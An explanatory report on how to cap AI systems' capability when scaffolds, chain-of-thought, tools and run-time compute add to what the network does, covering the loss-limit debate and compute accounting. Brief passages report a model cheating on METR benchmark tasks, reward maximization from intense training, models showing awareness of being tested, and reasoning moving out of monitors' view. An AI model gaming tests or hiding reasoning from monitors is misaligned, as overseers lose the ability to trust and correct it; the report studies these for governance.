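# Capping the non-network parts of an AI system: scaffolding, chain-of-thought and tools within a capability limit

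## The parts of an AI system and what a capability limit is

An AI system in use is a neural network plus the software around it. The network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. The surrounding software supplies the inputs, acts on the outputs and usually sends the results back to the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by a large group of researchers, distinguishes, for example, GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

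Proposals to limit AI capability often apply to the network, for instance to its size or the computation used to train it. But a system can become more capable without any change to its network if someone adds a search engine, more working time or a second network that checks the first. Anyone who wants a limit to cover these additions must first list them. The *aggregate* is the network together with everything that runs around it to produce an output.

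### One bug, followed through the loop

Auto-GPT is a good example of an AI system because all its parts are visible and simple. Toran Bruce Richards released it in March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model it mainly relied on.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample task in which an agent must fix a login page that lets visitors in when they leave the password field empty. The user asks for the fix in a single line and gives no further guidance. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) lists starting with an instruction and then working without guidance among the defining properties of such agents.

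At this point the *scaffold* takes over. It is an ordinary program that first assembles a prompt, the text that will go into the network. The user's line is only a small part of the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage in OpenAI's coding agent, where the prompt also includes a definition of every available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the folder it is working in.

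The next part is the *network*, which in the strict sense means only the weights and the arithmetic of one pass through them. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and the network computes one more token from these. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, and a pass through a large network takes many billions of them. To get a whole sentence, the software adds the new token to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the output is complete. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, points out that the model has no memory between calls and no loop of its own.

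The network usually writes intermediate text before it produces an action. This text is the *chain-of-thought*, and it matters because later passes take it as input. Auto-GPT's prompt called for "Thoughts", "Reasoning", "Plan" and "Criticism" at every step, so GPT-4 might write that the fault is probably where the code compares passwords, and that it should read that file first and change nothing yet. The international report illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it. A system that answers at once gives "sugar cube", while one that first writes out several candidates and compares them arrives at "coffee bean".

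After the chain-of-thought, the network writes a request in a fixed format, in this case to read the file with the login code. The network can only output text, so the scaffold recognises the request and carries it out. A *tool* is any outside program or service that the aggregate can reach this way, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. Another model can also be a tool. Auto-GPT already used the older GPT-3.5 this way, to summarise files.

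The scaffold now adds the file's contents to the prompt. It can also save a note in a longer-term store, which in Auto-GPT's default set-up was a file on the user's own machine. It needs the store because every model has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, enough to fill the window. To avoid this, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once the token count passes a threshold.

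The network then gets the longer prompt, which now includes the login code, and outputs an edit, which the scaffold makes. On the next round, the network outputs a request to run the tests. Two of the tests in Anthropic's sample task try an empty password and a missing one, and they pass only if the site refuses both. A test suite used this way is a *verifier*, a part that judges whether a candidate answer is right, so that the scaffold can keep it or discard it and try again.

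A verifier can greatly improve an AI system's results without any change to the network's weights. Suppose a network fixes this kind of bug in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The tests identify a patch that works, so the aggregate delivers a working fix about 83% of the time. Without them, the user wouldn't know which of the five patches to install.

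Codex ends its loop when the network's output contains no further tool request. Auto-GPT paused far more often, because by default the user had to approve every action, or a batch of a chosen size, by typing a letter. It also had a "continuous mode" without approvals, and the project's documentation, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, warned that this mode might run forever.

A 2023 post, *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, compares the parts of an AI system to those of a desktop computer (an LLM, or large language model, is the network in such a system). The network is the processor, the prompt is the working memory, the store of notes is the disk, the tools are the drivers that connect the machine to printers and screens, and the scaffold is the program. The comparison is helpful for thinking about limits because people already know that a better program can get more out of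 the same processor. It fails on reliability, because a language model doesn't give the same result every time, as a processor does. This is why long chains of calls went wrong so often in 2023.

*Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to produce the weights, all of it before the user typed anything. *Run-time compute*, which many sources call inference compute, is the number of FLOP the aggregate uses while it works on the bug. Run-time compute depends heavily on how the scaffold is written, even when the task and the network stay the same. In Codex, every call sends the whole conversation again, so the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin explains that storing and reusing earlier computation makes the compute needed to run the model grow in proportion to that length instead. FLOP/s is the rate of computation, in operations per second.

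There is less agreement on the names of the parts than on the parts themselves. Hugging Face's glossary exists because one of its authors asked at a 2026 machine-learning conference what "harness" and "scaffold" meant and got conflicting explanations. Some engineers use "harness" for the loop that calls the model and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions it works from. Others use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. This report calls everything that isn't the model the "scaffold", because the instructions and the loop both affect the output. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, code that alters the model's internals, such as further training, does not normally count as scaffolding.

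### What has changed since Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT was known for getting stuck. It repeated subtasks it had already done, lost track of the goal and ran up large bills. The loop has changed little since then, and an Auto-GPT user would have understood Bolin's account of Codex. But the networks inside the loop are very different. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning because it was prompted to, whereas developers now train networks to produce long chains of thought. According to the international report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from such later-stage training and from computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Agents also run for much longer and in teams. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model works on ambiguous problems for days, checks its own work and directs subagents, each of which takes on a piece of the task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable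 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that an earlier version cut months of engineering to days at the payments company Stripe.

### Bounds and caps

A *capability bound* is a limit on what the aggregate is able to do. "No system may be able to break into a hospital's computers without human help" would be one. A *cap* is a limit on some countable resource that is meant to enforce a bound: FLOP per task, calls per loop, copies running at once, kinds of tool. (A limit on pretraining loss, which is how badly a base network predicts unseen text, falls somewhere between the two.)

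The bound on capability is what people care about, since FLOPs themselves harm nobody. Enforcing it requires measuring capability, preferably before the system is in use, and the existing measurements are poor.

METR, an organisation that tests the most advanced models, expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, and METR called for much longer ones in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 if those runs were left out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success.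 METR considered none of these figures robust. If a law set the limit at 40 hours, whether the model was legal would depend on how cheating was scored.

Forecasting is no easier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisited predictions for 2026 made on 14 January that year and found a month later that those for software engineering already looked much too conservative. A legislator writing a bound for systems two years away is in a worse position than this researcher, who is an expert with good data.

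The central problem is that testers cannot test a scaffold that nobody has written yet. Anthropic's guide says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a test result for one pairing may not hold for another. AISafety.info says that users will inevitably build scaffolds to make a released model more powerful, and recommends that testers push the model as far as they can before release.

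Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that resources are easier to limit. The specialised chips that run AI software are scarce, expensive and very hard to manufacture, whereas the software can be copied at almost no cost and crosses borders freely. Auditors can also count the computation the chips do. The chips could even meter themselves, stopping after a licensed amount of computation until a regulator renews permission. Aguirre would cap both the total computation that goes into a network and the rate at which an aggregate of networks and other software may run, and he proposes a figure for each. He acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms may force the figures down over time.

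A cap on a resource is only as reliable as our knowledge of how much capability each unit of it provides. *Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, a short forum post, suggests allowing no model above a couple of hundred billion parameters (roughly, weights). A commenter replied that nobody knows the real limits of a model of a given size, and that early models are unlikely to be within a factor of ten of the most efficient ones possible. A model under the cap might therefore still be dangerous. The commenter also pointed out that a developer might get an oversized model past inspection by running it a few layers at a time, so that no running fragment exceeded the maximum.

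Caps can still be useful, but a cap needs to be based on a bound. Otherwise there is no reason to set it at one number rather than ten times that number.

### How much is due to the network, and what to do about the rest

Anyone setting a limit for a whole AI system has to work out how much of what the system does is due to the network, and what limit, if any, the other parts should have. If the network accounts for nearly everything, a limit on the network is enough, and rationing access to search engines would inconvenience users and add very little safety. If the other parts account for a lot, people can get around a limit on the network alone by building better versions of those parts.

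The Auto-GPT experiments of Yang and colleagues are a first example of the difficulty. They ran several networks in the same loop on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. Success depended almost entirely on which network was used. GPT-4 completed 48.5% of the tasks, an early Claude model 8.2% and GPT-3.5 7.5%.

The second benchmark was an online shopping simulator, where the added part was a small model trained for that shop. It offered five suggestions at each step, which the language model could use or ignore. With these suggestions, GPT-3.5's score rose from 12% to 23%, about the same as GPT-4 without help (24%). But the small model scored 22.7% alone, so GPT-3.5 may have contributed almost nothing. GPT-4 with the same suggestions reached 32%, better than either managed separately. In the household simulator, a single suggestion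 from a similar helper *lowered* GPT-3.5's score from 7.5% to 3%. The shopping test had only 50 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little, and all these networks are long out of date. Still, the same kind of addition helped one aggregate, hurt another and may have accounted for the whole score of a third, which makes it hard to credit any part with a fixed share of the result.

More recent writers also disagree about how much scaffolding adds. *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers and reports, holds that the harness increasingly determines how reliable agents are in practice, and cites order-of-magnitude gains from redesigning it around an unchanged model. AISafety.info is less enthusiastic. It says that a simple scaffold captures most of the value in most applications, cutting error rates by a factor of two or more on many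 kinds of task, but that the early hope that scaffolding alone would rapidly lead to general intelligence has not come true. These claims can both be right, since making an agent more reliable at work it could already sometimes do is different from giving it new abilities. Reliability still matters when setting a capability limit, because an agent that breaks into a system half the time is a much more serious problem than one with the same network that succeeds one time in fifty.

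## What a limit on the network alone leaves out

The simplest limit would apply to the network and ignore everything around it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit of roughly this kind. He wants AI developers to agree on common limits that use pretraining loss along with other measurements.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. To measure the loss, a tester gives the network text it has never seen. At each position the network assigns some probability *p* to the token that comes next in the text, and the loss is the average of −ln *p* over all positions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A network that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if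 it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability a network typically gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

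Pachocki chose this measure mainly because he argues that AI capability comes from training a good compressor, and that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the resulting intelligence. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since text that a network can predict takes less space to store. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the debate, also lists his practical reasons. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models have reached the top score on ordinary tests. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before the riskier stages of training.

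Under the proposal described in Davidmanheim's forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), developers would commit not to go past a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring chains of thought. A second limit would follow, and so on. According to the post, OpenAI staff described this as a direction rather than a worked-out rule.

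If Pachocki is right about harnessing, a limit on loss might also cover the rest of the aggregate, because scaffolds and tools would only draw on what pretraining had put there. But this also requires that the amount developers can draw from a given pretrained network stays roughly fixed, or at least grows slowly. Even if all the intelligence originates in pretraining, how much of it developers can use at a given time can still depend on their scaffolds and tools.

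### Equal loss, unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can do this for months after recording the loss.

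Kaplan supported the point by comparing models' losses with their scores on a capability index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version. The table shows the figures from Kaplan's post as 机器之心 reports them. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the OpenAI losses cannot be compared with the Anthropic ones.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
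|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the same figures for this pair and notes that the gap opened after pretraining. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025 with no visible change in loss.

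GPT-4.5 is a worse problem for a limit, because it has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A rule forbidding any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scores 137, and allowed o3, which scores 149. The same thing happens with two of Anthropic's newer models. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an index of 175.8, while Opus 5.5, released in September, had a higher loss of 0.243 and a higher index of 177.4. The difference is small, but a limit has to sort the models close to it correctly.

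Loss is still useful. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and its capability index rose from 140.5 to 179.4, so the two do move together over a long enough period, though not at the same rate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain found that loss across the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's account of the METR analysis.

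Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress over that time came almost entirely from later training and from the move to models that reason at length. A limit on loss set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have restricted very little for most of the next three years. In January 2025, Nicholas Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws relied on larger-scale pretraining as the path to capability just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time.

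### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Pairs of models can show that a gap exists, but Kaplan chose his to make a point, so they don't show how large the gap usually is. Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate the usual size in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He used the open-weight reasoning models that had a known base network and a score on Epoch's index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

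Because the weights were public, Ivanov could measure every base network's loss himself on the same texts, all of them newer than anything in the models' training data. He then fitted a linear equation:

index score = *a* + *b* × (loss of the base network) + *c* × (release date)

The relevant coefficient, *c*, is the expected difference in score between two models with equal loss released a year apart. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

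The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If developers had frozen loss and everything else had carried on as before, open-weight models would still have improved about half as fast as they did. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. He adds that halving it might still be worthwhile.

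The estimate is fairly robust for the models it covers. One criticism of OpenAI's figures is that they use only code, which might exaggerate the fall in loss because recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov repeated his calculation with web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Restricting the data to a single company's models changed the result more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error.

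Ivanov isn't sure this result applies to closed models, and he is especially unsure about a world with a cap in force. His 19 models come from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and later training. Under a cap, the money and researchers now devoted to pretraining would move to whatever was still allowed, and progress at a fixed loss could then be faster than 6.9 points a year. But it could be slower for the leading company, which can't copy methods that others have already worked out, as developers some months behind can. I would therefore treat the 52% as a sign that the gap is large, not as a forecast of what a cap would do.

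His points also can't be used to convert Kaplan's. Anthropic's index includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the index's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 therefore can't be equated with more than a year of open-weight progress.

### Later training and longer reasoning

These figures mix two kinds of improvement that a limit on an aggregate has to distinguish. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so its gains belong to the network, whereas longer reasoning at run time leaves the weights unchanged and adds only to run-time compute.

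Pretraining loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning or chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers can measure this loss before reinforcement learning starts, and OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, as overfeed.news reports. A model with a loss of 0.904 therefore keeps that loss whether it answers immediately or after an hour of work.

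o1 differs from GPT-4o in both respects. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length, and it then writes a long chain-of-thought whenever somebody uses it. The 15.5 points cover the training and the writing together. Ben Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), attributes much of the similar gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but part of what the training taught the network was how to make good use of a long chain-of-thought. To divide the credit, someone would need to know how well o3 does when it has to answer immediately, and how well GPT-4o does when a scaffold gives it the same amount of time.

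The Sonnet series is a little easier to interpret. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than 3.5, and neither model had an extended reasoning mode, so the gain seems to come mostly from a change in the weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did have such a mode, and it scored 7.6 points higher than 3.6. It is unknown how much of that gain came from better weights and how much from the extra reasoning.

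According to 机器之心, Anthropic ran the Claude models in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Each index score therefore measures a network in one particular set-up. Ivanov's calculation has a similar limitation. All 19 of his models reason before they answer, and his release-date coefficient includes the effect of everything other than loss that improved over those 18 months, such as better reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought.

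If nearly all of the gap came from reinforcement learning, a regulator could keep a limit on the network alone and apply it to the finished weights instead of the pretrained ones. If much of it came from reasoning at run time, that would not be enough, because a user could raise the whole system's capability after the inspection by letting it work for longer. Kaplan's and Ivanov's figures establish that a limit on pretraining is incomplete, but they do not show how much the non-network parts add. Measuring that requires experiments that change those parts while the weights stay fixed.

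### What developers would do under a cap on loss

The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond. One is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually shrink each adjustment to the weights, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. According to 机器之心's summary of the argument, each of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the product that comes out of reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, so they wouldn't complain. Making a model look weaker on a broad capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it has.

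Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be arbitrarily capable, but a single Z in the test text would give it infinite perplexity, because it assigns Z a probability of zero and −ln 0 is infinite.

Comparisons between companies can also go wrong without bad faith, because networks from different developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two networks predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. A tester can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind. Davidmanheim also thinks pretraining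 loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages it.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap would push work into reinforcement learning. A company could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained network and train it much harder afterwards. It could also move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan wrote this "may be a more dangerous path", because intense training against a badly designed reward can teach a network to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers wanted.

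Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score, and four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

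A cap on loss would also keep more of a model's reasoning in text that a monitor can read, which is a serious argument for Pachocki's side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without any chain-of-thought, so reasoning that used to be written out takes place inside the network. Kaplan accepts that this is a real drawback of stronger pretraining, but he expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well, and he considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk. Neither side has measured the two dangers on a common scale, so for now both rely on informed judgement.

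Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would cover reinforcement learning, which loss does not. But, like any test, it would miss scaffolds written afterwards.

### The same weakness in limits on training compute

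Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute to any limit on a model's capability. Training compute has a clear advantage over pretraining loss because it can include reinforcement learning. When a developer trains a small network intensively, the operations still count towards the total.

Total training compute is a poor guide to what the finished network can do. Kaplan disclosed in the same reply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a number that several laws use as a threshold. These include models that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so there is no large hidden stage that would raise the totals. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, pointed out that "most" allows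 for exceptions and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

Kaplan attributes recent gains more to better algorithms than to more computation. If a new method lets a developer reach the same result with a third of the operations, a cap of 10²⁶ operations allows a network that would previously have needed 3 × 10²⁶. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish says regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs to what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

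A lower threshold, such as the 10²⁵ that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, would bring more models under the cap but would still leave out all computation done after training.

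## Deciding what belongs to the network and what surrounds it

To cover the work an AI system does after training, a regulator first needs a list of the parts that do it. Many are easy to name. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists prompts, file systems, browsers, automatic checks, the code that starts subagents, and settings such as the maximum number of output tokens. Other parts are harder to place: a chain-of-thought is produced by the network but sits outside it, and a chess engine may do all the work credited to a language model.

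The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) represents an agent as the network's parameters, θ, and the scaffold, Σ, and defines its behaviour as the joint result of both. Even when we can't divide credit for the behaviour between them, we can find out where each part is, what it does and where it came from.

### Four questions about each part

A practical way to start is to trace one output, such as a finished bug fix, back through everything that affected it. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) name four ways an agent differs from the bare model inside it: its inputs, the actions open to it, its interactions with its surroundings, and its internal processing. Checking each one helps to find parts that are easy to miss, such as the code that adds a date and a source to every incoming message.

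For each part, the person making the list then asks:

- Where is its state? State is information that survives from one step to the next. The weights stay the same during use, so anything the agent found out a minute ago must be somewhere else.
- Where does its computation happen? It could be in a pass through the network, on the user's own processor or on another company's servers.
- Does removing it change the output?
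- Who supplied the skill it carries? The skill could come from the network's training, a programmer, another model or the user.

A part belongs to the network if its state is stored in the weights and its computation happens in a pass through them. Everything else surrounds the network. The answers about removal and skill don't change this classification, but they show what limiting the part would achieve.

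The removal test needs care because parts interact. Suppose an agent has two sets of tests that catch the same bug. Removing just one makes no difference, so someone who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. The thorough solution is to test every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this for planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of the agent. Each further part doubles the number, so ten parts would need 1,024. For a longer list, it's more realistic to remove parts one at a time and then remove as a group any that do the same job.

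Removing a part can also make an agent *more* capable. A sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and connections, is an example.

### Aguirre's compute causal graph

Anthony Aguirre's rule for what to include is the widest available. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the *compute causal graph* of an output as all digital computations whose results, if different, could have changed the output. This includes running the network, training it and preparing its training data. If another model produced some of that data, its training and data count too, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to believe it made no difference.

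Aguirre uses the graph to define three quantities:

- *Training Compute* is the total computation in the graph of a network, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- *Output Compute* is the total computation in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- *Inference Compute Rate* is the compute used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between the two outputs.

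Suppose a network took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁸ FLOP over 100 seconds to answer a question. The Output Compute is 10²⁵ + 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly all of it from training. If the next answer takes the same compute and time, the training compute is in both totals and cancels out, so the Inference Compute Rate is 10¹⁸ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network, adds its own computation and the computation used to generate its data to the original total. Distillation trains a small network on the outputs of a larger one, and Aguirre counts the training of both. A small network that took 10²³ FLOP to train on the answers of a 10²⁵ FLOP network therefore has a Training Compute of slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But if a developer trains several trial models and discards some based on human judgment, the discarded models don't count.

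This last exemption leaves a large loophole. A developer could train 20 networks with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and have an employee pick the best. The winner's Training Compute would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a program made the choice instead, the exemption wouldn't apply and the total could be 10²⁶ FLOP.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count all 20, because trying several versions is an integral part of developing a model. They agree with Aguirre about distillation. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but excluded the cost of the stronger model that helped train it.

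The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more lenient and let developers leave out the computation used to train the larger model in distillation. Developers must still count the computation used to generate private training data, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

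### Does every web page count?

Web search is a good test of Aguirre's rule because it connects an aggregate to millions of other people's computers. The recursion stops at any page a person wrote. The search engine's own work counts, including its ranking of pages it didn't return, because a different ranking could have changed the answer.

When a network reads a page that a language model wrote, the network's Output Compute includes the compute used to train that model. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), an earlier version of Aguirre's proposal, cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training and a leaked figure of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token for its use. At that rate, GPT-4 would use only about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a page of 1,000 tokens. But if a small network trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reads the page before answering, its Output Compute rises from about 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.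 Further pages by GPT-4 add very little, because the graph is a set and includes GPT-4's training only once.

The computation behind a machine-written page counts unless a person has changed the page significantly. Nobody could apply this rule to the open web, because most pages don't indicate whether a model wrote them and Aguirre doesn't define a significant change.

Casper and colleagues offer a workable cut-off, though they wrote it for developing models, not for using them. They exempt resources that anyone can get for free, partly because the history of these resources is often impossible to trace and partly because everyone else has them too. If the same rule were applied to search, the search engine's work for the agent would count, but the work behind public pages would not. Paid queries to a private model would still count.

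A developer could abuse the exemption by having a powerful model work out thousands of solutions and posting them online for a weaker model to find. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar trick in training and suggest still counting anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months.

### Hard cases

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains chain-of-thought with an analogy. A person is solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, but every ten seconds they lose all memory of their work. In each interval they can read the board and add one word, so they have to write down anything they'll need later. In the same way, only the text so far carries information from one pass of a network to the next. Software also stores intermediate results to save time, but the network could recompute them from the text.

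A chain-of-thought holds its state outside the network, but the network does the computation, using a skill it learned in training. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones. It could also add 10 to each number before writing it down, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 when reading it back. The new list works just as well, but only for a program that subtracts the 10. A network's reasoning text may likewise be much less useful to another network, even if it looks like ordinary English. The text should be listed as a surrounding part, since a scaffold can shorten or delete it, but the ability to use it belongs to the network.

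A fixed prompt is also outside the network, although the network does the computation on it. The skill may come from the prompt's author. Ten pages on diagnosing a faulty database may contain a great deal of expertise, unlike an instruction to think step by step, which contains none. If a person wrote those pages, they add almost nothing to Output Compute, because the recursion stops at the person. This is a weakness of any rule that counts only computation, because such a rule gives human know-how a value of zero, however much it improves the result.

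When a language model calls a chess engine, the engine chooses the moves, using skill that its makers supplied. The combined system would play much worse without the engine, which would play just as well on its own. The system can play chess at the engine's level, but this shows very little about the network.

Other tools leave more of the work to the network. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (*AutoHarness*, 2026) report that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the model write programs that check whether a move is legal, so the scaffold could reject an illegal move and ask for another. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with these checkers won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Flash still had to choose the moves, so most of the playing skill remained in the network.

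A second network used as a tool needs its own entry, because it has its own weights and Training Compute. A system can contain several networks that each comply with a limit, and Aguirre accepts that enough of them, properly connected, might amount to the superhuman AI he wants to prevent. He argues that such a system would probably be easier to manage than a single giant network, because its parts can communicate in language that people can read.

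Running many copies of one network adds state and run-time compute but no new weights. If a thousand copies of the 10²⁵ network worked on each answer for the same 100 seconds, Output Compute would rise by only 0.01%, but the Inference Compute Rate would be a thousand times higher. A much longer chain-of-thought, however, would barely affect either of Aguirre's measures. If a single copy works for 1,000 seconds instead of 100, it uses ten times the compute in ten times the time, so the rate doesn't change and Output Compute hardly does. The list should therefore record the length of the chain-of-thought separately.

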